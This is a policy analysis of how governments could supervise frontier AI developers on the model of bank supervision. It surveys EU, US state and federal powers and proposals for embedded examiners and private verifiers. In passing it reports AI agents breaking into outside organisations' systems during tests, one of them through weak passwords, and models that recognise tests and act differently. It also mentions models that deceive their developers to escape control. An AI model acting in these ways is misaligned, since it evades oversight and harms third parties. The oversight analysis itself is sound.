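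Finding the people may be harder than finding the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts needed to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Fully supervising thirty developers would take 1,200 staff, but not all of them would have to be AI researchers, because supervisors mostly examine how a company manages risk and only occasionally investigate the risk itself. Britain has shown that a government can at least provide more money and staff than CAISI has. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, though neither body has direct regulatory powers.

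### No capital ratio for AI

A bank supervisor can start with the bank's capital ratio, which compares its capital with its risk-adjusted assets. The underlying figures come from accounts that have to balance, so an auditor can check them. Mehta, who wants to adapt the Basel III international bank rules to AI, concedes that nothing similar exists for AI capabilities. Supervisors of AI developers would also lack the market warning that comes when investors and lenders begin to doubt a bank.

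He proposes several substitutes. One of them, effective compute-at-risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it turned against its developer's intentions:

**risk score = training computation × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 has a score equal to 40% of its training computation. If the developer isolates the model almost completely, reducing its reach to 0.01, the score falls to 0.8%. Mehta worries that this would make a very capable model look harmless just because it is isolated for now, so he sets a minimum reach for such models. A developer could also halve the model's score by persuading the regulator that its autonomy was 0.4 instead of 0.8.

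Mehta replies that bank ratios are estimates too, and regulators find them useful even though banks game them. Banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and they tend to choose favourable assumptions. Under the latest Basel rules, the figure a bank uses must be at least 72.5% of the figure a standard method gives. Mehta similarly wants regulators to write standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and developers to disclose both the standard score and their own. This helps only if the standard tables are roughly right, and AI regulators have little experience comparable to the long record of loan losses that bank regulators can draw on. Mehta acknowledges that his scores might give false assurance, and wants to test them in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

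Bennett sees the lack of an agreed measure as a reason for supervision, because fixed rules need a good measure even more than officials with discretion do. He is probably right, but without a rule, an examiner has little to cite when an AI company objects, and outsiders will struggle to tell a reasonable decision from a lenient one.

### Oversight without a safety net

Governments insure bank deposits, and central banks lend to banks in a panic. In return, banks accept supervision. AI developers receive neither, so they have less reason to cooperate and can argue that the government has less right to inspect them.

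The history of banking weakens this objection. The OCC was supervising national banks about seventy years before federal deposit insurance existed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that supervised its own members before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled it if it failed the examination. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could similarly refuse to deal with AI developers that reject supervision. They acknowledge that a developer facing a very costly order could withdraw from such an agreement, so lasting supervision would need a law. A legislature can pass one without offering anything in return, as with laws that require restaurants to admit food inspectors.

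The safety net for banks also limits the damage when supervision fails. A central bank can supply cash to stop a panic from spreading. Mehta points out that governments have no equivalent tool if a dangerous AI system spreads.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

Juneja and Sane think regulators can judge a firm by its results if they can observe the harm, trace its cause, and reverse it or compensate the victims. Otherwise regulators have to control in advance what the firm does. Juneja and Sane want banks to build AI systems that meet these conditions by recording every decision, limiting what the system may do, and keeping an older version ready in case the new one goes wrong. An AI developer could do much the same with a model that runs on its own computers. But if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall all the copies.

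Bank supervisors usually escalate step by step, and sometimes they wait too long. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the Swiss supervisor had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss authorities could still arrange for a rival bank to take it over. If a supervisor hesitated that long over a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the authorities might have no comparable remedy. An AI supervisor would therefore need the power to stop a company before it took an irreversible step, and would have to be willing to use it on incomplete evidence.

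Test results may also be misleading, because some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A bank's loan file does not change when an examiner opens it. Examiners can look for other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but they would still depend partly on the same tests as the developer.

### Work that can move abroad

Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older ways of checking people in power, from referees to vehicle recalls, and admit that each fails in some way when applied to frontier AI. Peer review, for example, is too slow. They think bank supervision is weak because it stops at national borders. A developer could respond to an order by moving the work to another country.

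Banks also operate across borders, and governments have found a partial solution. Authorities from 28 jurisdictions agree on common standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and each country's supervisors apply them. Mehta believes that an agreement on AI between the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to discourage companies from moving. Bennett notes that nearly all frontier development takes place in two countries, the United States and China. Having so few countries involved should make an agreement simpler, but these two are rivals.

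An American supervisor could not send examiners to a Chinese developer. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at some tasks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Moonshot said Kimi K3 trailed two leading American models overall. Supervision could still reduce the risks that American companies create, but Chinese competition would strengthen their argument that supervision puts them at a disadvantage.

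### If many more companies catch up

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reasoned that if the leading developers stalled, many other companies could catch up, and regulators would struggle to watch them all. He was writing in early 2025, amid reports that simply training larger models was producing smaller improvements.

Supervisors might face the same problem even if the leaders stay ahead. Other developers, including some that publish their models, have tended to match the leaders' earlier models within months or a few years. Suppose only six companies today can build a model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon. In three years the same six might still be the most advanced, but thirty companies might be able to build a model that dangerous. A supervisor that covered only the six most advanced would miss most of them, and covering all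 thirty would bring the costs described above. Supervising a company would also do little to control how others use copies of a model once the company has published its weights.

Bennett proposes tiers, like those bank regulators use, with full teams for the leading companies and lighter oversight for the rest. Caputo suggests that regulators who can't follow every company could instead follow the main sources of progress, such as a new training method, because there will probably be fewer of those. They could also monitor similar models as a group. He admits that this would fail if small models became dangerous in ways nobody predicted. Officials would also lose much of the detailed knowledge of each firm that makes bank supervision valuable.

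Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most advanced companies to need special regulation even if there are many AI developers, because some risks will appear at those companies first. They say they don't have a very good answer for other developers. If dangerous models became widespread, governments could restrict who may own and use them, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in making power grids and other critical infrastructure harder to attack.

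## What regulators can already demand from frontier developers

Several governments can order a frontier developer to hand over information, and the European Union can also order it to fix or withdraw a model, but no government has examiners working full time on a frontier developer. The table lists the main powers as of December 2026, along with two arrangements that depend on the developer's consent.

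| Who may ask | For what | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for refusing or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents and other information | A need to assess compliance | Set in each request | Up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| European Commission | Access to a model, including source code | Documents were not enough, or a possible large-scale risk | Set in each request | Same |
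| EU AI Office | Entry to premises in the EU, records, answers from staff (AI products only) | Its own initiative or a complaint | During the inspection | Up to 1% of sales or €7.5 million for misleading answers; police help against obstruction |
| California | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | An incident; the calendar | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
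| New York, from January 2027 | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same, plus work on a frontier model in the state | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk; every three months; renewal every two years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal Trade Commission | Written reports, documents, testimony | A study or an investigation | Set in each order | Court action and daily fines; false reports are a crime |
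| Committees of Congress | Documents, testimony under oath | An inquiry related to legislation | Set in each subpoena | Prosecution for contempt or lying |
| CAISSI; UK AI Security Institute | Access to models for testing | The developer's agreement | Negotiated | None for refusing |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment and a filing on the algorithm | A public service that could sway opinion | Filing within ten working days of launch | Warnings, fines or suspension |

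### Europe's escalating powers

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) on the European market. All of them must, among other things, document their models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. Until August 2, 2026, the office could only engage informally with developers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, but it can now compel them to comply.

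Lawmakers designed the powers to escalate. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, officials start by requesting documents or any other information they need to assess whether the developer is complying. They do not have to suspect a violation. They could, for example, ask for the results of every test of a model's hacking ability. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, but the Act sets no standard time limit. The company may answer through its lawyers, whereas bank supervisors can put the same question to several employees and compare the answers.

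The second step is an evaluation of the model itself, which Article 92 allows if the documents were not enough or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and request access to the model's source code.

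Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A developer may also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. This resembles the exchange of openness for leniency that Wills describes. Accepting commitments probably saves time, but it also lets the developer propose the remedy first.

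Under *Article 101*, a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules on models, refusing access, ignoring a corrective measure and giving false or incomplete answers, so a developer cannot reduce the maximum by staying silent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, developers also have the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product surveillance.

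A 2026 amendment lets officials enter a developer's offices, which none of the powers above allow. It applies to AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and not to the underlying models as such. It covers systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with exceptions listed in the European Commission's *Article 75*, such as some systems that police forces provide. During an inspection, officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. The AI Office may also order a company to preserve data, and may recover the full cost of its supervision where it finds violations.

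These powers are strong, and are the closest thing in AI law to Wills's food inspector opening the refrigerators. However, officials may enter only premises in the EU, and American developers do much of their research in the United States. The amendment also allows remote inspections. Nobody has tested how far officials inspecting a chatbot could investigate the development of its model.

### What the Commission has done so far

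The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29 and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

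The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv only that they included leading developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead. Under the rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, does not treat simple requests separately, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not reply.

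By then the Commission had a more specific concern, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, one of Anthropic's testing partners misconfigured a security test, which gave the model Claude access to the real internet when it should have been in a simulation. Claude got into the systems of three organizations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

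On November 9, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about such incidents the previous Friday. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, in which case even an honest report would be incomplete.

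KultureGeek reports that the replies arrived on November 24, about four months after the first disclosures. Some of that delay is understandable, since the Commission had no binding powers until August. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission first contacted the companies about the incidents in October. A bank supervisor with a team already following the company could have started asking questions the day after the news broke.

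Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a corrective measure against either company, so there is little evidence yet about how it would use its stronger powers.

The companies may also have a legal defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into use. But it requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to do so. If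 the companies won the argument that the exemption applies, the AI Office would have much less authority over testing, the stage at which the most worrying incidents of 2026 occurred.

### Reports to California and New York

Two American states have laws that explicitly mention internal use. California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical.

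Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy specifying which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework must explain how the developer assesses the catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every three months, though California lets it propose another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers.

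The summaries are the weakest part. Neither state automatically receives the test results or logs behind them, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking whether a summary is accurate. Summaries can also become outdated. A developer might assess an internal model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the developer decides which changes are large enough to disclose and may judge each one too small. The laws also require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

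Frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but only if the event meets the legal definition. California's definition covers some incidents that injure or kill people, harm from a catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's computers during a security exercise, without hurting anyone, might therefore fall outside the definition.

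The fines are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek $1 million for each missing report, false statement about catastrophic risk or failure by a developer to follow its own framework. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales takes in that much roughly every 26 minutes. Bad publicity may well worry a company more than the fine.

New York, unlike California, will have a list of the frontier developers it oversees. Its law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement every two years. Other staff in the department know how to examine a company, but the reporting duties alone do not put examiners inside one.

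### When a regulator needs the facts before it can ask for them

A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, demands information about it, checks whether the company is complying, and then enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence can fail for internal deployment. To show that the law applies, the regulator may need facts that only the company knows, such as how much computation went into a model and how the company uses it. But the regulator may have no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

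A company could train a powerful model and use it only to design better models, so that no customer would complain about it and no outside researcher would test it. An official could use the training records to prove that the model was above the legal threshold, but could not demand them without first proving that it was. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a federal bill that would let officials request code and model weights but would penalise only developers that release a model without complying. They think a company could break such a law unnoticed for years, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

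The strict form of this problem mostly concerns companies that regulators have never heard of. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models that plainly bring them under these laws, so a regulator knows whom to ask but may not know what to ask about. New York's register has the same limit, since it will show which developers exist but not which unreleased models they are running.

The EU has somewhat narrowed the gap in oversight of models used internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. Kwon and Casper agree that the Act would probably cover most frontier models that companies use internally, although no court has confirmed this. They still expect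 the Commission to receive less information about internal models than about released ones. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a detailed report when a model goes on the market. For a model that never does, officials would mainly see the developer's general safety policy and, if something went badly wrong, an incident report.

One remedy is to let officials regularly ask a company which models it is running and what it uses them for, so that they don't have to discover a model before asking about it. Article 91 may already permit this, and the Commission's November questions about how many incidents had occurred were similarly broad. A developer could object that details of an unreleased model are not necessary for assessing its compliance. A law that covered the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would weaken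 that objection.

### Federal orders and subpoenas

The US federal government has no frontier AI law to enforce, but its older investigative powers apply to most companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can order a company to answer written questions about its business without suspecting it of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the FTC used such orders to study the deals linking Microsoft, Amazon and Google to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff published their findings a year later. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of chatbots on children.

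On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe that included Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand documents and testimony in an investigation, and a court can enforce its demands. The agency's main legal standard, a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, covers only part of AI safety. A developer that advertised safeguards it knew had failed could be guilty of deception. A deception case would be harder to build against a developer that openly admitted its model was dangerous and released it anyway, though the FTC might argue that the release was unfair.

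Congress may soon be more active. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects the party intends to investigate. A committee can subpoena internal emails and question executives under oath. If a company refuses, Congress can refer it for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case.

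Congressional hearings would let the public judge a company's answers for themselves, which confidential supervision does not. But a company that expects to see its documents on television will volunteer as little as possible. Committees also move on to other subjects, and they cannot order a developer to change a model. They can only embarrass the company, press regulators to act or write a new law.

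### Access by invitation

CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, so developers can legally decline them. Its predecessor signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News.

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on consent, and in some cases it has seen more than regulators with legal powers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its own models without being pressed. The comparison shows that a technically skilled agency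 can gain substantial access without legal powers while developers want its help. It does not show that voluntary arrangements work better than legal ones, because the Commission's compulsory powers were still three months away.

An agency that can test new models only with the developer's permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing the developer over earlier ones. This incentive resembles material capture. Developers can also choose which models to share, and they may be least willing to share the ones they use only internally.

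China requires any company offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials can ask about training data and inspect the service. The assessment focuses heavily on what the service might say, including politically forbidden content. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

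### Which of these powers amount to supervision

California's law does not meet Wills's definition of supervision, which requires both access and discretion. The state receives what developers write, and its main response to a violation is to sue. New York also mostly requires reporting, although its new office could be a starting point for closer oversight. The FTC and Congress can look much deeper, but they investigate particular concerns rather than follow a developer from month to month. CAISI and the British institute have technical access but no authority to demand changes.

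The EU's powers come nearest to close supervision. Its officials can ask questions without suspecting a violation, test a model if the answers are inadequate, and choose between informal talks, binding commitments, corrective measures and fines. But they lack the standing access that would let them notice a problem nobody had reported. They could partly make up for this by sending the same developers detailed requests every month, since Article 91 does not limit how often they may ask. That would require enough staff to read the replies, enough technical skill to recognise an evasive one, and a willingness to keep pressing American companies while President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target them.

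## Proposals for a frontier AI supervisor

Several American proposals would put government officials, or private inspectors acting for the government, inside frontier developers. The proposals come from members of Congress, advocacy groups and the developers themselves. They differ mainly on who should do the checking and whether a developer may use a model before the checks are finished.

### A year at an invented company

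The design closest to bank supervision is the August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. *The Frontier Scenario*, a story by ARI's Morgan Plummer, applies the blueprint to a fictional developer, Unicorn AI.

Unicorn can tell on its own that the law covers it, because the thresholds are fixed amounts of computation and spending. Within 60 days it files a safety framework, which the regulator approves and publishes. A few weeks later, 10 to 12 embedded examiners move in, about as many as the Fed has at a big bank. They are government officials who work full time on one supervised firm, and Unicorn may not refuse them. They read its internal test results and the records of who raised a concern with whom, and they meet regularly with the safety staff. They do not approve research or sit in on product decisions.

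The examiners are at Unicorn every day, so they learn what is normal there. If a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, they notice and ask why. A distant agency that relied on written reports might learn only that the company had completed the evaluation.

A separate federal team tests the models. Each specialist tests for one kind of danger at every developer, much as in a horizontal examination. The team tests a new model before internal deployment and again before release. It uses a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do, including what it would currently refuse to do.

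Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Suppose it gives notice on March 1 and plans to start on April 15. If the testers get access immediately, their 30 days end on March 31. In the story, they find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests showed, and good enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's safety framework. The chief examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to answer, or until April 7 if the letter is sent on March 31. Unicorn replies with a plan for better tests and more safeguards, and does not use the model while it carries out the plan. The dispute takes a few weeks and never becomes public.

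Unicorn has to wait because its own framework requires it. This makes the decision hard to attack as arbitrary, but also heavily dependent on where the company set its threshold. The regulator's minimum standards limit how lenient a framework can be, and the regulator updates them as it learns from all the developers. It can also issue emergency orders against imminent and severe harm, though ARI expects it almost never to need them. Unicorn also self-reports each quarter how much of its research it has automated, although the examiners file their own estimates.

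ARI presents the story as an illustration, not a prediction, and it is not evidence that the design would work. In the story, Unicorn disagrees politely and then complies, but a company about to lose its lead to a competitor might contest every finding. The testers have 30 days, which they can extend only by giving a reason in writing. If they find nothing in time, Unicorn may go ahead.

The plan looks affordable. Unicorn is the twelfth company covered by the fictional law. Under the same pay assumptions as before, teams of 12 at twelve companies would cost about $86 million a year, including an equal number of testers and other support staff.

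### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would supervise companies most closely. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. The government would set the safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer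 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. No bank supervisor has a comparable power over how quickly banks innovate. To enforce the growth limits, officials would have to measure capabilities well enough to tell when a company had exceeded its limit.

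This design relies less on the companies' word than the other two bills do, because officials would run the tests themselves. But it depends heavily on the government's ability to hire good evaluators. Those evaluators would also work alongside the people whose models they were judging, which is what worries Kwak. ARI's separate testing team would be a sensible addition, since its members would move between companies and have less time to grow attached to any one.

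Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would check the models, so officials would usually learn about them second-hand. Because the licence is a condition of release, it would do little about a model that a company only used internally.

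The FRONTIER Act has the lightest requirements of these proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The duties grow with the developer's size, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. Every covered developer has to publish information about its models and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also needs a safety framework and an annual independent audit. The spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The bill also counts spending by affiliated companies, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), so a developer could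 not get under the threshold by splitting itself up.

Trahan published a revised outline on November 19, and its main change concerns state law. H.R. 9925 would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law would, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

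Like MONITOR, the revised FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. A developer would therefore have considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe enough, as long as its verifier agreed. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked instead for mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government.

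None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. California and New York could therefore keep adding duties of their own, and states would still be watching the developers if the federal regulator became too friendly with them. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, which the original FRONTIER Act was partly meant to prevent.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill probably would not have applied to that break-in. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began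 during a test of an unreleased model.

### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a developer cannot release a model until it has convinced the agency that the model is acceptable. Under other kinds of supervision, the supervisor usually has to find something wrong with a model to stop it. Drug companies run expensive trials largely because they could not sell their drugs without them. AI developers might similarly produce better evidence of safety if they needed it to sell their models.

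Requiring approval also protects the public better than setting a deadline when the agency is short of staff. Suppose five developers each produce four new models a year, and the agency has one testing team that needs a month for each model. The team can test only 12 of the 20. If developers may proceed once a deadline passes, the other eight are released untested, whereas an approval requirement holds them back until the team can test them. Developers would then have a reason to lobby for a bigger testing budget, rather than to keep it small as they would under a deadline, but they could also press the agency to test faster and less carefully.

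Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of the book on capture discussed earlier, has studied the American drug regulator for decades. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell doubt that its methods would transfer easily to AI. A drug is a fixed substance, but it is hard to say what the "product" is when a developer keeps retraining a model and connecting it to new tools. Drug trials measure harms that doctors can roughly anticipate, while for some AI harms nobody can give meaningful odds. The risks may also spread to people who never use the model, and several companies may share responsibility, because one trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, which might later make approval more practical.

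Their objections are strongest against one-time approval. An agency could keep watching what the company does with a model after approving it, which would reduce the problem of changing products, but the agency would then need supervisors as well. The problem of unknown odds would remain because someone would still have to decide whether to approve the model.

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of a frontier AI supervisor. A 2025 bill would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Energy Department (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve advanced models, and to ban superintelligence permanently (Tom's Guide, *A new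 bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Her framework is modeled on national bank charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new federal authority would charter AI companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need approval from Congress. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and executives would certify each quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying. The charters would give the government a great deal of influence over developers. They would also give established companies an obvious way to keep rivals out, by lobbying Congress to refuse them charters, and a similar arrangement benefited the airlines Stigler described.

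### Private inspectors

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for regulating whole companies, has also proposed leaving much of the supervision to private bodies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests that the government authorise and oversee these bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would gain some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

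The best argument for private verifiers is that they can pay market salaries for expensive AI experts and change their methods as quickly as AI changes, without waiting for a new regulation. Competing verifiers can also try different approaches. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the July FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers without writing any one testing method into law. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work was poor.

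A verifier's customers are the companies it verifies. A developer that can choose among several verifiers has an incentive to pick a lenient one, and a strict verifier may lose business. The threat of losing its licence helps keep a verifier strict only if the government can recognise poor work before a disaster reveals it. Officials could learn something from smaller incidents, but they would need their own technical staff to judge whether the verifier should have foreseen the problem. Fathom itself wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

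A single industry-funded body would avoid this competition for customers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one on July 14, 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund and that a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees. Under the plan, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to deploy a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template.

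This body could hire people at industry salaries and start work before Congress passed any legislation. Developers might also trust it with more information than they would give a government department. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, who wrote the Council's analysis, consider a FINRA-style body a potentially reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. Two of them previously held senior AI posts, at the National Security Agency and the national standards institute.

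A supervisor funded by the AI industry could face the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. The comparison fits competing verifiers better than a single compulsory body, because a company selling debt could switch to another rating agency. But a single body would still need the industry's money and probably its staff. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, though critics worry that the public members may acquire conflicts of interest over time. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies, and foreign governments may not accept the judgement of an organisation funded by American companies.

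Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate standard-setting from testing. Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry could fund the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. This seems a good division, because a developer gains much more from a weak standard than from a cheap computer. They also want the body to have guaranteed access to models, since it could otherwise examine only what each developer was willing to show.

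As described, the Hassabis plan begins its reviews with release. To cover internal deployment as well, it would need to start them earlier, as ARI and the SAFE AI Act do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's federal framework would require developers to submit models to the government's testing centre before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that this requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the centre could keep up with the testing. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if the tests were unfinished by a set deadline. The framework also assumes that a new industry of private assessors would appear. The Institute points out that, with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent.

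The framework has some force because developers would remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption. A company that released a model after a bad test result would have a hard time defending that decision in court. A lawsuit could compensate some victims, but only after the harm, and it would not help if the harm were too large for the company to pay for.

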